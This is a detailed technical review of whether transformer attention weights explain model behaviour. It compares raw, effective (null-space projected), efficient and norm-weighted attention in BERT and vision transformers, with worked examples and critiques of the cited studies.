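In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran the equal-weights check on both kinds of model. On MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, equal weights reduced a BiLSTM's accuracy from 0.667 to 0.659 and DistilBERT's from 0.779 to 0.599. On film-review sentences, DistilBERT lost only two points. A finding that the weights hardly matter may therefore reflect the task as much as attention. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information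 Theoretic Perspective* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training produced different weights for classification but not for question answering or inference between sentences.

However, attention weights in transformers can also be manipulated. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words while still relying on them, and this worked for self-attention with only a small drop in accuracy.

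The correlation argument is harder to apply to transformers. It rested partly on the finding that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. For the BiLSTM, the other methods had an average τ of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. For DistilBERT, whose attention they traced back to the input using rollout, the other methods agreed with one another even less (0.11) than they agreed with attention (0.17). Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation can't measure the quality of an explanation unless the true ranking is known, and a low correlation with one gradient score is not enough to reject attention as an explanation in a transformer.

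### The case for attention inside one head

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, make a more modest claim for attention that avoids most of this dispute. They argue that attention weights soundly describe what one head does with the vectors it receives. The weights are the exact coefficients of the head's sum of value vectors, so they require no approximation or choice of baseline. On this view, attention weights and input gradients can disagree and both be correct, because the weights describe one step while the gradients describe the whole path from the words.

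To compare the two within a head, Pascual and colleagues used Hidden Token Attribution (HTA), which Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had introduced. HTA measures how sensitive one vector inside the network is to another and divides by the total over all tokens. For a head's output o_i and the vectors x_j that enter the layer:

HTA_ij = ‖∂o_i/∂x_j‖ / Σ_k ‖∂o_i/∂x_k‖

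The scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, as attention weights do.

They ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,800 MNLI examples of 6 to 64 tokens and correlated the two sets of scores for each of the 144 heads. The average Pearson correlation, which compares the scores' values and not only their ranks, was above 0.85 in 90% of heads and above 0.7 in all but two. The average rank correlation was above 0.95 in 75% of heads and below 0.9 in only four.

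The value path of the gradient explains this match. Along that path, the derivative of o_i with respect to x_j is α_ij W_V. W_V is the same for every token, so it cancels when HTA divides by the total, leaving exactly α_ij. If the value path were the only one, the correlation would be 1 in every head. Pascual and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the gradient being a first-order approximation. A more specific cause is that HTA also includes the key and query paths. The key path also contains the factor α_ij, which helps keep the correlation high.

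Pascual and colleagues use the match to validate HTA, taking attention as the reference. The same match can't then serve as independent evidence for attention. It also can't show that either score measures contribution, because on the value path both leave out the length of the value vector. The three-token head from the single-head derivation makes this concrete. If we measure each matrix of derivatives by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, its scores are:

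| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HTA, value and key paths | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Length of the weighted value vector | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Attention and HTA have a Pearson correlation above 0.99 here, but the token that both rank first adds the shortest vector to the head's output. The correlation between the attention weights and the lengths of these vectors is −0.90. Modarressi and colleagues describe the original HTA as a measure of sensitivity. Before using it to judge other scores, they multiply the derivatives by the input vectors, as in gradient×input, which earlier studies had found more faithful.

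### How far hidden vectors are mixtures of words

In the first layer, the vectors entering a head are the word embeddings, so a local description also describes the words. In later layers, each vector already mixes information from different tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured the extent of this mixing by applying HTA from the input embeddings to the hidden vectors of pretrained BERT-base, using 408 sentence pairs with an average length of 58 tokens.

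After the first layer, a token's own embedding accounted for a median of 30.6% of the sensitivity of the vector at its position. This share fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, the token at a position was always the largest contributor to the vector there. Another token contributed more at 18% of positions by layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers.

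The mixing is uneven. Equal shares among the 58 tokens would be about 1.7% each, but even in the last layer the token at a position typically contributes about six times that to the vector there. Of the other tokens, its nearest neighbours contribute the most on average, although the contribution of distant words grows in deeper layers. The [CLS] vector is an exception because it draws mainly on the tokens around the first [SEP]. Brunner and colleagues connect this to pretraining, in which BERT used [CLS] to predict whether the second segment followed the first.

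These percentages are shares of sensitivity, so they don't measure how much of a word's content survives in a vector. In a separate test, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input embeddings, then picked the closest token in the same text. This recovered the right token 93% of the time. A vector can therefore identify its word even when most of its sensitivity is to changes in other words. So a label such as "strategy" on a column of a last-layer attention heatmap identifies the right word but leaves out most of what the vector depends on.

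Pascual and colleagues compared each head's attention weights with HTA traced back to the input words. After four layers, the Pearson correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. The median rank correlation fell below 0.7 by layer 3 and below 0.25 in the last layer. The within-head correlations had stayed high, so the divergence comes from mixing in earlier layers.

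Tracing attention back to the input words also changes what the heads appear to do. In early layers, heads attended mostly to earlier positions in the text, and in late layers mostly to later ones. With tracing, this shift largely disappeared after layer 4, because the later positions already contained information from earlier words. Heads that seemed to attend almost entirely to [SEP] drew on words from across the text, because the [SEP] vector had already collected information from them.

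### Whether a local description is enough

Bastings and Filippova object that people who consult attention weights usually want to know which words a prediction depended on, and a description of one step doesn't show this. They add that researchers sometimes judge attention by comparing it with gradients, and that those researchers might as well use the gradients directly.

Defenders of the local reading can reply that it was never meant to explain a prediction. Pascual and colleagues say that attention maps are inadequate for drawing conclusions about the model's input, and Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention inside a network is a legitimate subject of study. One example of a finding from such study is the shift from earlier to later positions, which Pascual and colleagues also saw in German and Arabic versions of BERT. The shift is a property of the heads, whether or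 not it helps to explain any single output.

The reply works, but accepting it means giving up raw attention as a measure of saliency, and many people still use attention that way. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), attention weights are a common explanation for vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, because the weights directly represent interactions between tokens. After the first layer, those interactions are between vectors that each mix information from several tokens, and a heatmap over words or image patches does not show this.

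The claim that attention weights describe a single head also needs narrowing. Serrano and Smith's test was local, ignoring everything before the attention layer, and the weights were still a worse guide to the decision than the gradients were. That doesn't contradict Pascual and colleagues, who describe the head's output and not the decision. But a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean that a token supplied 70% of the head's output, since its value vector may be short. Even as a coefficient, the weight can be ambiguous in longer texts. Pascual and colleagues stopped at 64 tokens, the number of components in each of BERT-base's value vectors, because beyond that length different attention weights can produce exactly the same output.

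## The view that weights should be projected out of the null space

When a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have components, many sets of attention weights give the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved this and derived a correction from the proof. They split the weights into a part that determines the head's output and a part that becomes zero when multiplied by the value vectors, and keep only the first, which they call effective attention.

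### Why the weights are not unique

Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output on a text determines them uniquely. Let d_s be the number of tokens and d_v the number of components in a value vector, which is 64 in BERT-base. If we stack the vectors that enter the layer as the rows of a matrix E, then multiply by the head's value matrix W^V and by H, its slice of the output projection, we get

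T = E W^V H

Row j of T is f(x_j), the transformed value of token j. If a position's attention weights form the row vector a, the head's output at that position is aT.

The rank of T is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. E has only d_s rows, and W^V and H have rank at most d_v, so

rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v)

The left null space of T contains every row vector n for which nT = 0. Its dimension is d_s − rank(T), which is at least d_s − d_v. Adding such an n to the attention weights a leaves the output unchanged, because (a + n)T = aT.

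Softmax weights must be positive and sum to one, so a + n is an alternative set of *attention* weights only if it meets both conditions. For a + n to sum to one, the entries of n must sum to zero. This adds one equation, which leaves at least d_s − d_v − 1 dimensions. Requiring positive weights doesn't reduce that number, because every entry of a is above zero and a + n stays positive if n is short enough. With 64-component values, alternatives therefore exist for any text of 66 tokens or more.

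| Input, with 64-component heads | Tokens | Null space, at least | With entries summing to zero, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, medium text | 128 | 64 | 63 |
| BERT, longest text | 512 | 448 | 447 |
| Vision transformer, 196 image patches and a class token | 197 | 133 | 132 |

Attention weights can change considerably without changing the output. Suppose three tokens have the one-component values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that the output is 1.7. The vector (1, −2, 1) is in the null space and sums to zero. Adding almost 0.15 times this vector gives weights close to (0.65, 0, 0.35), and subtracting almost 0.2 times it gives weights close to (0.3, 0.7, 0). The output is still 1.7 in both cases, but the first token has the most weight in the first case and the second token has the most in the second.

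The proof doesn't guarantee that the alternatives are so different. If the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same null vector can only move them between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). Brunner and colleagues point out that weights can't move far in a direction that lowers one already near zero. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token may therefore have infinitely many alternatives that are all close to the original.

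### What the projection keeps

Effective attention is the raw weight vector minus its projection onto the left null space:

a⊥ = a − P(a)

The part P(a) contributes nothing, since P(a)T = 0, so a⊥ gives the same output as a. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, spell out how to compute it. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix of value vectors as V = UΣWᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per token, and each has a singular value that measures how strongly V responds to it. The columns u_k whose singular value is zero span the left null space, so

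a⊥ = a − Σ_k (a·u_k) u_k

Using V instead of T makes no difference as long as H has full rank. The calculation has to run for each of BERT-base's 144 heads on every text. It roughly doubled Sun and Marasović's evaluation time, for example from about 11 minutes to 21 on QNLI, a question-answering task.

The same quantity has a closed form that is easier to interpret. With o = aT for the head's output, G = TᵀT, and G⁺ for the pseudo-inverse of G (its inverse, if it has one),

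a⊥_j = o G⁺ f(x_j)ᵀ

The raw weights enter this formula only through o. Any two sets of weights that give the same output from the same values therefore have the same effective attention, which is what the correction is for. It is also the shortest weight vector that gives this output. In the example, the effective weights are 1.7/14 times the values:

| Weights | Token 1 (value 1) | Token 2 (value 2) | Token 3 (value 3) | Sum | Output |
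|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.7 |
| One alternative | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Effective | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.7 |

The effective weights don't sum to one, and their order is the reverse of the raw order. They can also be negative. If token 3 had the value −1, the output would be 0.9 and the effective weights would be 0.15, 0.30 and −0.15, because token 3's value has the opposite sign to the output. Sun and Marasović add that effective weights can exceed one, but they can't, because positive weights that sum to one form a vector of length at most one, and a projection never lengthens a vector.

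Brunner and colleagues knew they could have kept the sum of the weights at one by using the smaller null space, whose vectors sum to zero. They chose the larger one because it contains everything that has no effect on the output, and they suggest that the signs of the projected weights may carry useful information.

### What happens to the attention on [SEP]

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT-base on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The Pearson correlation between the two was exactly 1 below 64 tokens and fell as the passages got longer. Some of that fall would occur whatever the weights were. If the values spanned a random 64-dimensional subspace, the projection would keep on average half the squared length of a 128-token weight vector, and the correlation would be about 0.7. The fall therefore confirms the dimension count but doesn't show that the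 lost weights have anything in common.

The middle-layer peak in attention to [SEP] disappears in effective attention, and so does the sharp peak on full stops and commas between layers 10 and 12. An earlier gradient-based study had already suggested that attention to [SEP] has almost no effect, and the projection expresses that idea algebraically.

Brunner and colleagues also inspected one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of soldiers. Most of its raw attention was on [CLS], [SEP] and nearby words. The effective weights were more even, and the attention on both markers disappeared. The largest effective weight between distant words linked "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from one example.

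Sun and Marasović took up the question on five tasks from the GLUE benchmark. RTE and QNLI ask whether one text follows from or answers another, MRPC and STS-B compare the meaning of two sentences, and SST-2 asks for the sentiment of a single sentence. They fine-tuned BERT-base with ordinary attention and replaced it with effective attention at test time. Then they applied a neural network from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* that sorts attention maps into five patterns. In vertical maps, all tokens attend to the same few tokens, mostly [CLS] and [SEP]. In diagonal maps they attend to their neighbours, and in block maps to their own sentence. The remaining classes are a mix of vertical and diagonal, and a heterogeneous class for everything else. The shares, in per cent, changed as follows:

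| Task | Vertical, raw → effective | Vertical + diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
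| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

Vertical maps became much rarer on every task except SST-2, and block maps became more common. Sun and Marasović take this as evidence that effective attention reveals features of the task that attention to the markers had hidden.

The percentages may not be fully reliable. The raw figures for RTE and QNLI are the same in four of five columns, which may be a copying error. The pattern classifier was trained on about 400 hand-labelled maps of raw attention, none with negative entries, and reached an F1 of 0.86 on them. It also put 38.5% of the raw SST-2 maps in the block class, although that class is meant for inputs with two sentences.

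A more direct comparison used the last layer's weights from [CLS] to each type of token. Under raw attention, [SEP] was one of the two most attended types on every task but QNLI. Under effective attention, it remained in the top two only on SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. Attention to [CLS] barely changed, contrary to the example from layer 4. Sun and Marasović suggest that the two tokens differ because BERT uses [SEP] in pretraining but [CLS] only in fine-tuning. This is doubtful, because BERT's pretraining also used [CLS].

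They also compared attention before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most with either kind of attention, so this check doesn't favour one over the other. None of the experiments tests faithfulness, and more weight on nouns makes a map easier to interpret without making it a better guide to the prediction. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it determines the output by design.

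### Whether padding produced some of the changes

Some of these results are surprising given the length of the texts. A text of up to 64 tokens should normally have no null space, so its effective and raw attention should be identical. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (2025) reports that training examples average 27.8 tokens in STS-B, with three quarters at 31 or fewer, and 53.2 in MRPC, with three quarters at 62 or fewer. If the test examples are similar in length, the projection should leave at least three quarters of the STS-B maps unchanged. But the share of block maps rose by 32 percentage points, more than the remaining quarter could produce.

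Padding could explain this. Programs often extend short texts to a fixed length with filler tokens, and a mask reduces the attention weight on the filler to zero, but the filler tokens still have value vectors. If their rows stay in the value matrix, a 28-token text padded to 128 has a null space of at least 64 dimensions, and the projection can move weight from real words to filler. Suppose a text has one real token with weight 1 and one filler token with weight 0, and both have the value 1. The projection gives each token an effective weight of 0.5, although the filler contributed nothing to the output.

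Sun and Marasović set the maximum length to 128 and otherwise used the default settings of the Transformers library. A posted copy of *run glue*, Hugging Face's fine-tuning script for these tasks, pads every text to 128 tokens by default. Sun and Marasović's appendix also defines d_s as the maximum input length and derives the null space from it, which would be consistent with padded inputs.

SST-2 sentences are short enough that *Sparse Teachers Can Be Dense with Knowledge* (2022) limits them to 64 tokens, half the limit for the other GLUE tasks. Padding should therefore affect SST-2 at least as much as STS-B, but SST-2's pattern shares changed least. This may be because the classifier's labels are unreliable for single sentences, or because maps can differ even when their shares are similar.

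The paper doesn't mention padding, so settling the question would require a rerun that removes the padding rows before the projection. Until then, the changes on STS-B and MRPC are weak evidence about how BERT uses [SEP]. Brunner and colleagues' results don't have this problem, since a correlation of exactly 1 for inputs below 64 tokens means they excluded padding.

### Whether a head could produce the alternative weights

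Wiegreffe and Pinter criticized Jain and Wallace for using alternative weights that no trained network had produced. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise a similar objection to the null-space proof. The proof shows which weights give the same output, but not whether queries and keys could generate them.

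If the keys have d_k components, the matrix of query–key scores for a text has rank at most d_k. The logarithms of an alternative attention matrix give the scores needed to produce it, up to a constant for each row. For a text of d_s tokens, the rank of those scores can be as high as d_s − 1, even when the constants are chosen to minimize it. A head with 64-component keys therefore cannot produce some alternative matrices once the text exceeds 65 tokens.

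To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder to classify film reviews, then selected reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they drew 1,000 random alternatives from the null space, with positive weights that summed to one. Every alternative required scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

Random draws are a poor way to look for exceptions, though, because score matrices of rank 64 are so rare among 128-by-128 matrices that a draw would practically never produce one, even if infinitely many met the conditions. Counting dimensions suggests that many do meet them. For a text of 128 tokens, 64-component queries and keys that can take any value generate a family of attention matrices with 64 × (2 × 128 − 1 − 64) = 12,224 dimensions. Keeping the head's output the same at every position imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 equations. That leaves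 at least 4,032 dimensions of alternatives, half of the 8,064 that exist without the limit on rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the weights are more identifiable than the original proof implied.

They propose two changes to the architecture. The first is to use smaller keys. By the same count, 32-component keys generate a family with 7,136 dimensions, fewer than the number of equations, so in general no alternatives would be left. The second is to make each head's value vectors as long as the token embeddings (512 components in their model) and to add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. On film reviews, this removed the null space for texts of up to about 380 tokens.

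Neither change reduced accuracy on the ten datasets tested. On film reviews, the standard design with 64-component keys reached 80.3% accuracy, and the version with longer values reached 87.7%. With one-component keys, the two designs reached 88.4% and 88.8%. A head whose keys are single numbers can only form very simple attention patterns, so these tasks may depend little on attention. Both changes require training a new model, so they can't help explain an existing BERT.

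The objection limits what the proof shows about a trained head, but it matters less for the projection, which relies only on P(a) having no effect on the output. That holds even when no choice of queries and keys would generate a⊥, which is often the case because a⊥ can have negative entries.

### Weights that sum to one

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object to negative weights. They argue that people can't easily interpret a head's output as a mixture of value vectors when some of the shares are negative. They therefore use the smaller null space that Brunner and colleagues considered and set aside. They append a column of ones to T and project the weights onto the space spanned by the columns of this larger matrix. The result, which they call efficient attention, gives the same output as the raw weights, and each row sums to one. For the values 1, 2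 and 3 and the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the efficient weights are about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18, much closer to the raw weights than the effective weights are.

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a probability distribution. Their proof uses induction on the number of tokens, but the induction step fails. With the same values and raw weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. They sum to one and give the correct output, 1.03, but one is negative. Efficient attention therefore has the same defect Naim and Asher criticize in effective attention.

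Their experiments use the kind of network Wiegreffe and Pinter used, not transformers. Replacing raw weights with efficient ones typically changed the predicted probabilities by 0.02 to 0.03 on four datasets. The two sets of weights are algebraically guaranteed to give the same probabilities, so this comparison only checks the numerical accuracy of the calculation.

Naim and Asher then compared the efficient weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter's original models with those of the adversaries, which make similar predictions from different attention. They report that the efficient weights are nearly the same, but by one of the distance measures in their appendix the gap ranges from 0.15 on news topics to 0.70 on newsgroup posts. The theory doesn't imply that the weights should match here. Efficient weights have to be the same only when both the value vectors and the head's output are the same, and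 two networks can predict the same label even when both differ.

In a final test they replaced each weight α with 1 − α, projected the result, and found clearly different predictions. The new weights sum to d_s − 1 instead of one, which makes the attention output much larger for a long text, so a change in the prediction is unsurprising.

Efficient attention does have one advantage that Naim and Asher don't mention. It stays the same when the same vector is added to every token's value, while effective attention can change. BERT's value bias is such a vector, and because the attention weights sum to one, it shifts the head's output by the same amount whatever the weights are. If we subtract 2 from each value in the example, the values become −1, 0 and 1, and the effective weights change from 0.12, 0.24 and 0.36 to 0.15, 0 and −0.15. Brunner and colleagues and Sun and Marasović both write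 the value matrix without the bias, but including it would be just as reasonable and could rank the tokens differently. The difference should usually be smaller in BERT, where the values have 64 components instead of one.

One projection can also change weights that the other leaves alone. The three-token head from the single-head derivation had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on two-component values. No other weights that sum to one give the same output, so efficient attention leaves them unchanged. Effective attention changes them to 0.01, 0.23 and 0.10.

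### What the projection holds fixed

Both versions assume that only the head's output on this particular text matters. They treat the value vectors as fixed and the weights as numbers that can vary freely. Changing one word changes the values and therefore the null space, so weights that cancelled before the edit may affect the output afterwards.

The weights also sum to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and [SEP] has a value vector of zero. Its effective weight is zero, since it adds nothing to the output. But if we mask [SEP] out of the softmax, the weights on the other tokens become ten times as large, and so does the output. The attention on [SEP] was keeping the output small, which its effective weight doesn't reflect.

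The null space also excludes changes in attention that have only a small effect on the output. If two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), the values are linearly independent, so the null space contains only the zero vector and effective attention equals raw attention. Yet moving all the weight from one token to the other changes the output by only 0.001. This is one reason a correlation of 1 below 64 tokens doesn't mean that every weight in a short text matters. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) describes the strict null space of learned matrices as brittle and also includes directions with small singular values. The paper studies the null spaces of a transformer's weight matrices, not of the value vectors for one text, but including such directions would work here too. It would require choosing a threshold, and the corrected weights would then reproduce the head's output only approximately.

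A classifier's label usually depends on less than the whole output of a head. Suppose the class score depends on the head only through the readout, so that y = Σ_j α_j g_j. If we project with the column of g's in place of T, the effective weight of token j becomes

y g_j / Σ_k g_k²

This is proportional to g_j, the gradient with respect to the attention weight. The raw weights now affect only the common factor y, so they don't influence the ranking. So the more narrowly we define the output that counts, the less of the original attention remains after projection.

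Researchers seem to have rarely used the projection itself in 2025 and 2026. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) cites Sun and Marasović's paper. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), which uses attention to find unsupported passages in generated text, compares raw attention with a version corrected by multiplying each weight by the length of the token's transformed value vector, rather than by projection. Sun and Marasović had already noted that this alternative avoids the computationally intensive decomposition that projection requires.

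## The view that weights should be scaled by the size of the value vectors

*What Does BERT Look At?* found that BERT-base puts more than half of its attention in layers 6 to 10 on [SEP]. An even spread would give [SEP] about 1/64, since it occurs twice in a text of 128 tokens. But the paper also found that small changes to those weights would barely affect the model's output. Most researchers now accept the explanation that the vectors those weights multiply are short.

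### Heavy attention with little effect

Heads may use [SEP] as a "no-op", a place to put attention when the head's function doesn't apply. In one layer 8 head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead collected information about a whole segment for other heads to read, the [SEP] position should attend broadly to the segment, but it gave more than 90% of its attention to the two [SEP] tokens.

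To test this, *What Does BERT Look At?* computed the gradient of BERT's pretraining loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. The paper concludes that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

This gradient is g_j from the single-head derivation, so a gradient near zero means [SEP]'s value adds almost nothing in the direction that affects the loss. Neither a near-zero gradient nor an effective weight of zero means the head would work equally well without [SEP].

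### The length of the weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the formula for the output of a head, Σ_j α_ij f(x_j). The attention weight is only one of the two factors in each term, so they propose to score token j by the length of the whole term:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Norm-weighted attention scales each attention weight by the size of its value vector. It assumes that a larger vector has more influence on the output and that the vector's direction doesn't matter. Unlike effective attention, it can change the weights in a text of any length.

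Kobayashi and colleagues make the same argument against gradients. If b = Σ k a, the gradient of b with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. Using that gradient as a's contribution ignores the size of a, just as using α_ij as token j's contribution ignores the size of the vector it multiplies. They are criticizing the gradient norms that Pascual and colleagues computed within a head, and they acknowledge that real attention isn't linear like the example.

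The single-head derivation supports this for the value path, but gradient×input does include the size of the vector. Conversely, the gradient in *What Does BERT Look At?* includes the value vector but leaves out the weight.

### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences with an average of 122 tokens. They first checked how much ‖f(x)‖ varies, since scaling by a constant length would not change the ranking of tokens. Within a head, the standard deviation of this length was on average 22% of its mean. In one head in layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

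Most of this variation comes from the transformation f. Layer normalisation keeps the incoming vectors at similar lengths, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the mean. But in the inspected heads, f stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

A spread of 22% rarely reorders two tokens when one has ten times the attention weight of the other. The correction matters most where length and weight vary together, which happens with the special tokens and punctuation:

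| Token type | Rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

An appendix gives the second quantity in the −0.69 correlation as the weighted length ‖αf(x)‖, but the table's caption and the argument in the text both use ‖f(x)‖. Within one head and one text, each [SEP] token has a single transformed value vector, regardless of how much attention each position gives it. The correlation must therefore come mainly from differences between heads, layers and texts. Heads that attend heavily to [SEP] tend to give it a short vector. Kobayashi and colleagues also plotted norm-weighted attention by layer and found that [SEP] contributed little in any layer, which supports the no-op explanation.

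Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors. They ranked words by frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, with the most frequent word first, and averaged over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with ‖f(x)‖ and 0.06 with α. They conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower attention weights.

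The second half of this conclusion is too strong. [SEP], [CLS], commas and full stops are among the 50 most frequent of about 30,000 word types, and they receive a lot of attention. Without them, the correlations are 0.69 for length and 0.28 for attention. So among ordinary words, attention also tends to be higher for rarer ones, though the relationship is weaker than for length.

### Word alignment in translation

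These measurements show that the two scores differ, but not which is better. To compare them with an outside standard, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model, a transformer whose decoder attends to the encoder's vectors for the German text while writing the English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with human alignments. The alignment error rate is 0 for a perfect match and 100 for no match.

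They read the attention at two different moments: when the decoder outputs the English word, and one step later, when it takes that word as input. Averaged over five training runs, the error rates were:

| Moment and layer | Raw attention | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Word as output, mean of layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word as output, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word as input, mean of layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
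| Word as input, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Norm weighting reduced the error in every row. Its lowest error was between those of two standard statistical alignment programs, GIZA++ (21.0) and fast_align (28.4). In a model with eight heads per layer instead of four, norm weighting reduced the best-layer error from 38.7 to 26.3 with the word as input.

The choice of moment lowered the best-layer error for raw attention by 18 points, a larger effect than the choice of score had. The gain from norm weighting seems to have the same cause as the [SEP] result. Raw attention often went to the end-of-sentence marker, whose transformed value vector is short. Choosing that marker counted as leaving the word unaligned, so a score that gives the marker less weight recovers missing pairs.

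This tests plausibility. It shows that norm weighting is closer to what people would mark, which is some evidence that it reflects the translation process, but nobody tested whether removing a German word changed the English word.

### Why heads attend to short vectors

A head's attention weights sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has no useful information to add. It can leave the current token's vector almost unchanged by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. [SEP] is well suited to this because it occurs in every input and BERT's pretraining never masks it.

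Heavily attended tokens also receive larger gradients on their value vectors during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to v_j is α_j times the gradient with respect to the head's output. If the output is unhelpful, the value vector of a token with 90% of the attention receives a gradient nine times as large as that of a token with 10%.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, studied this behaviour because a few extremely large activations in transformers make it hard to store the models' numbers in 8 bits. In BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, more than 97% of these outliers in two late layers were at [SEP], full stops and commas. In the head linked to the most common outlier, almost all the attention went to these tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the head added very little.

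They attribute the outliers to the score gap that softmax needs to concentrate attention on one token. To put 99% of its attention on one of 128 tokens, a head must score that token about 9.4 higher than the others, if the others score equally, and about 11.7 higher for 99.9%. Layer normalisation limits how far a vector can stand out, so the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to produce a very large component. A weight of exactly zero would need an infinite gap, so training never quite stops increasing the gap.

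If this is right, the outliers should shrink when a head has another way to add nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two changes. Clipped softmax stretches the weights so that the smallest can fall slightly below zero, then sets negative weights to exactly zero. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1.

In BERT-base pretrained from scratch, clipping reduced the average size of the largest activation from 735 to 21.5, and gating reduced it to 39.2. BERT predicted masked words slightly better with either change. In a vision transformer, the same measure fell from 359 to about 74 with clipping and 80 with gating. Stretching the weights at the top instead, so that they could be exactly one, did not help. These results are good evidence that heads need a way to do nothing. The explanation is incomplete, though, because clipping worked poorly on a small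 decoder and the researchers could not say why.

### Attention sinks with short and ordinary values

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a large share of attention from many positions. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the sinks in vision transformers are often patches of plain background or other uninformative parts of the image.

In principle, a head could also add nothing by attending to several long vectors that cancel. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that this becomes impossible once one token has nearly all the attention. If a sink s receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

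‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For example, if the sink gets 90% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 1 and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.22. They also trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and copy the others. In every run, the head learned to use a sink with a value vector near zero instead of value vectors that cancel.

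However, some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found many of these in deeper layers, where the heads with these sinks added nearly the same vector to every position. In early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Attention maps look alike in both cases, but norm weighting distinguishes them.

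Fesser and colleagues then edited the sinks and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the value to zero changed little, but removing the attention to them disrupted the patch vectors much more. This confirms, in a different kind of encoder, the warning about [SEP] that a token can have a norm-weighted score near zero even though the head depends on the attention that token receives.

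The effect of removing a sink also depends on where the attention it received goes instead. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when an image sink was removed in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, its attention moved to a sink in the text and the answers stayed nearly the same.

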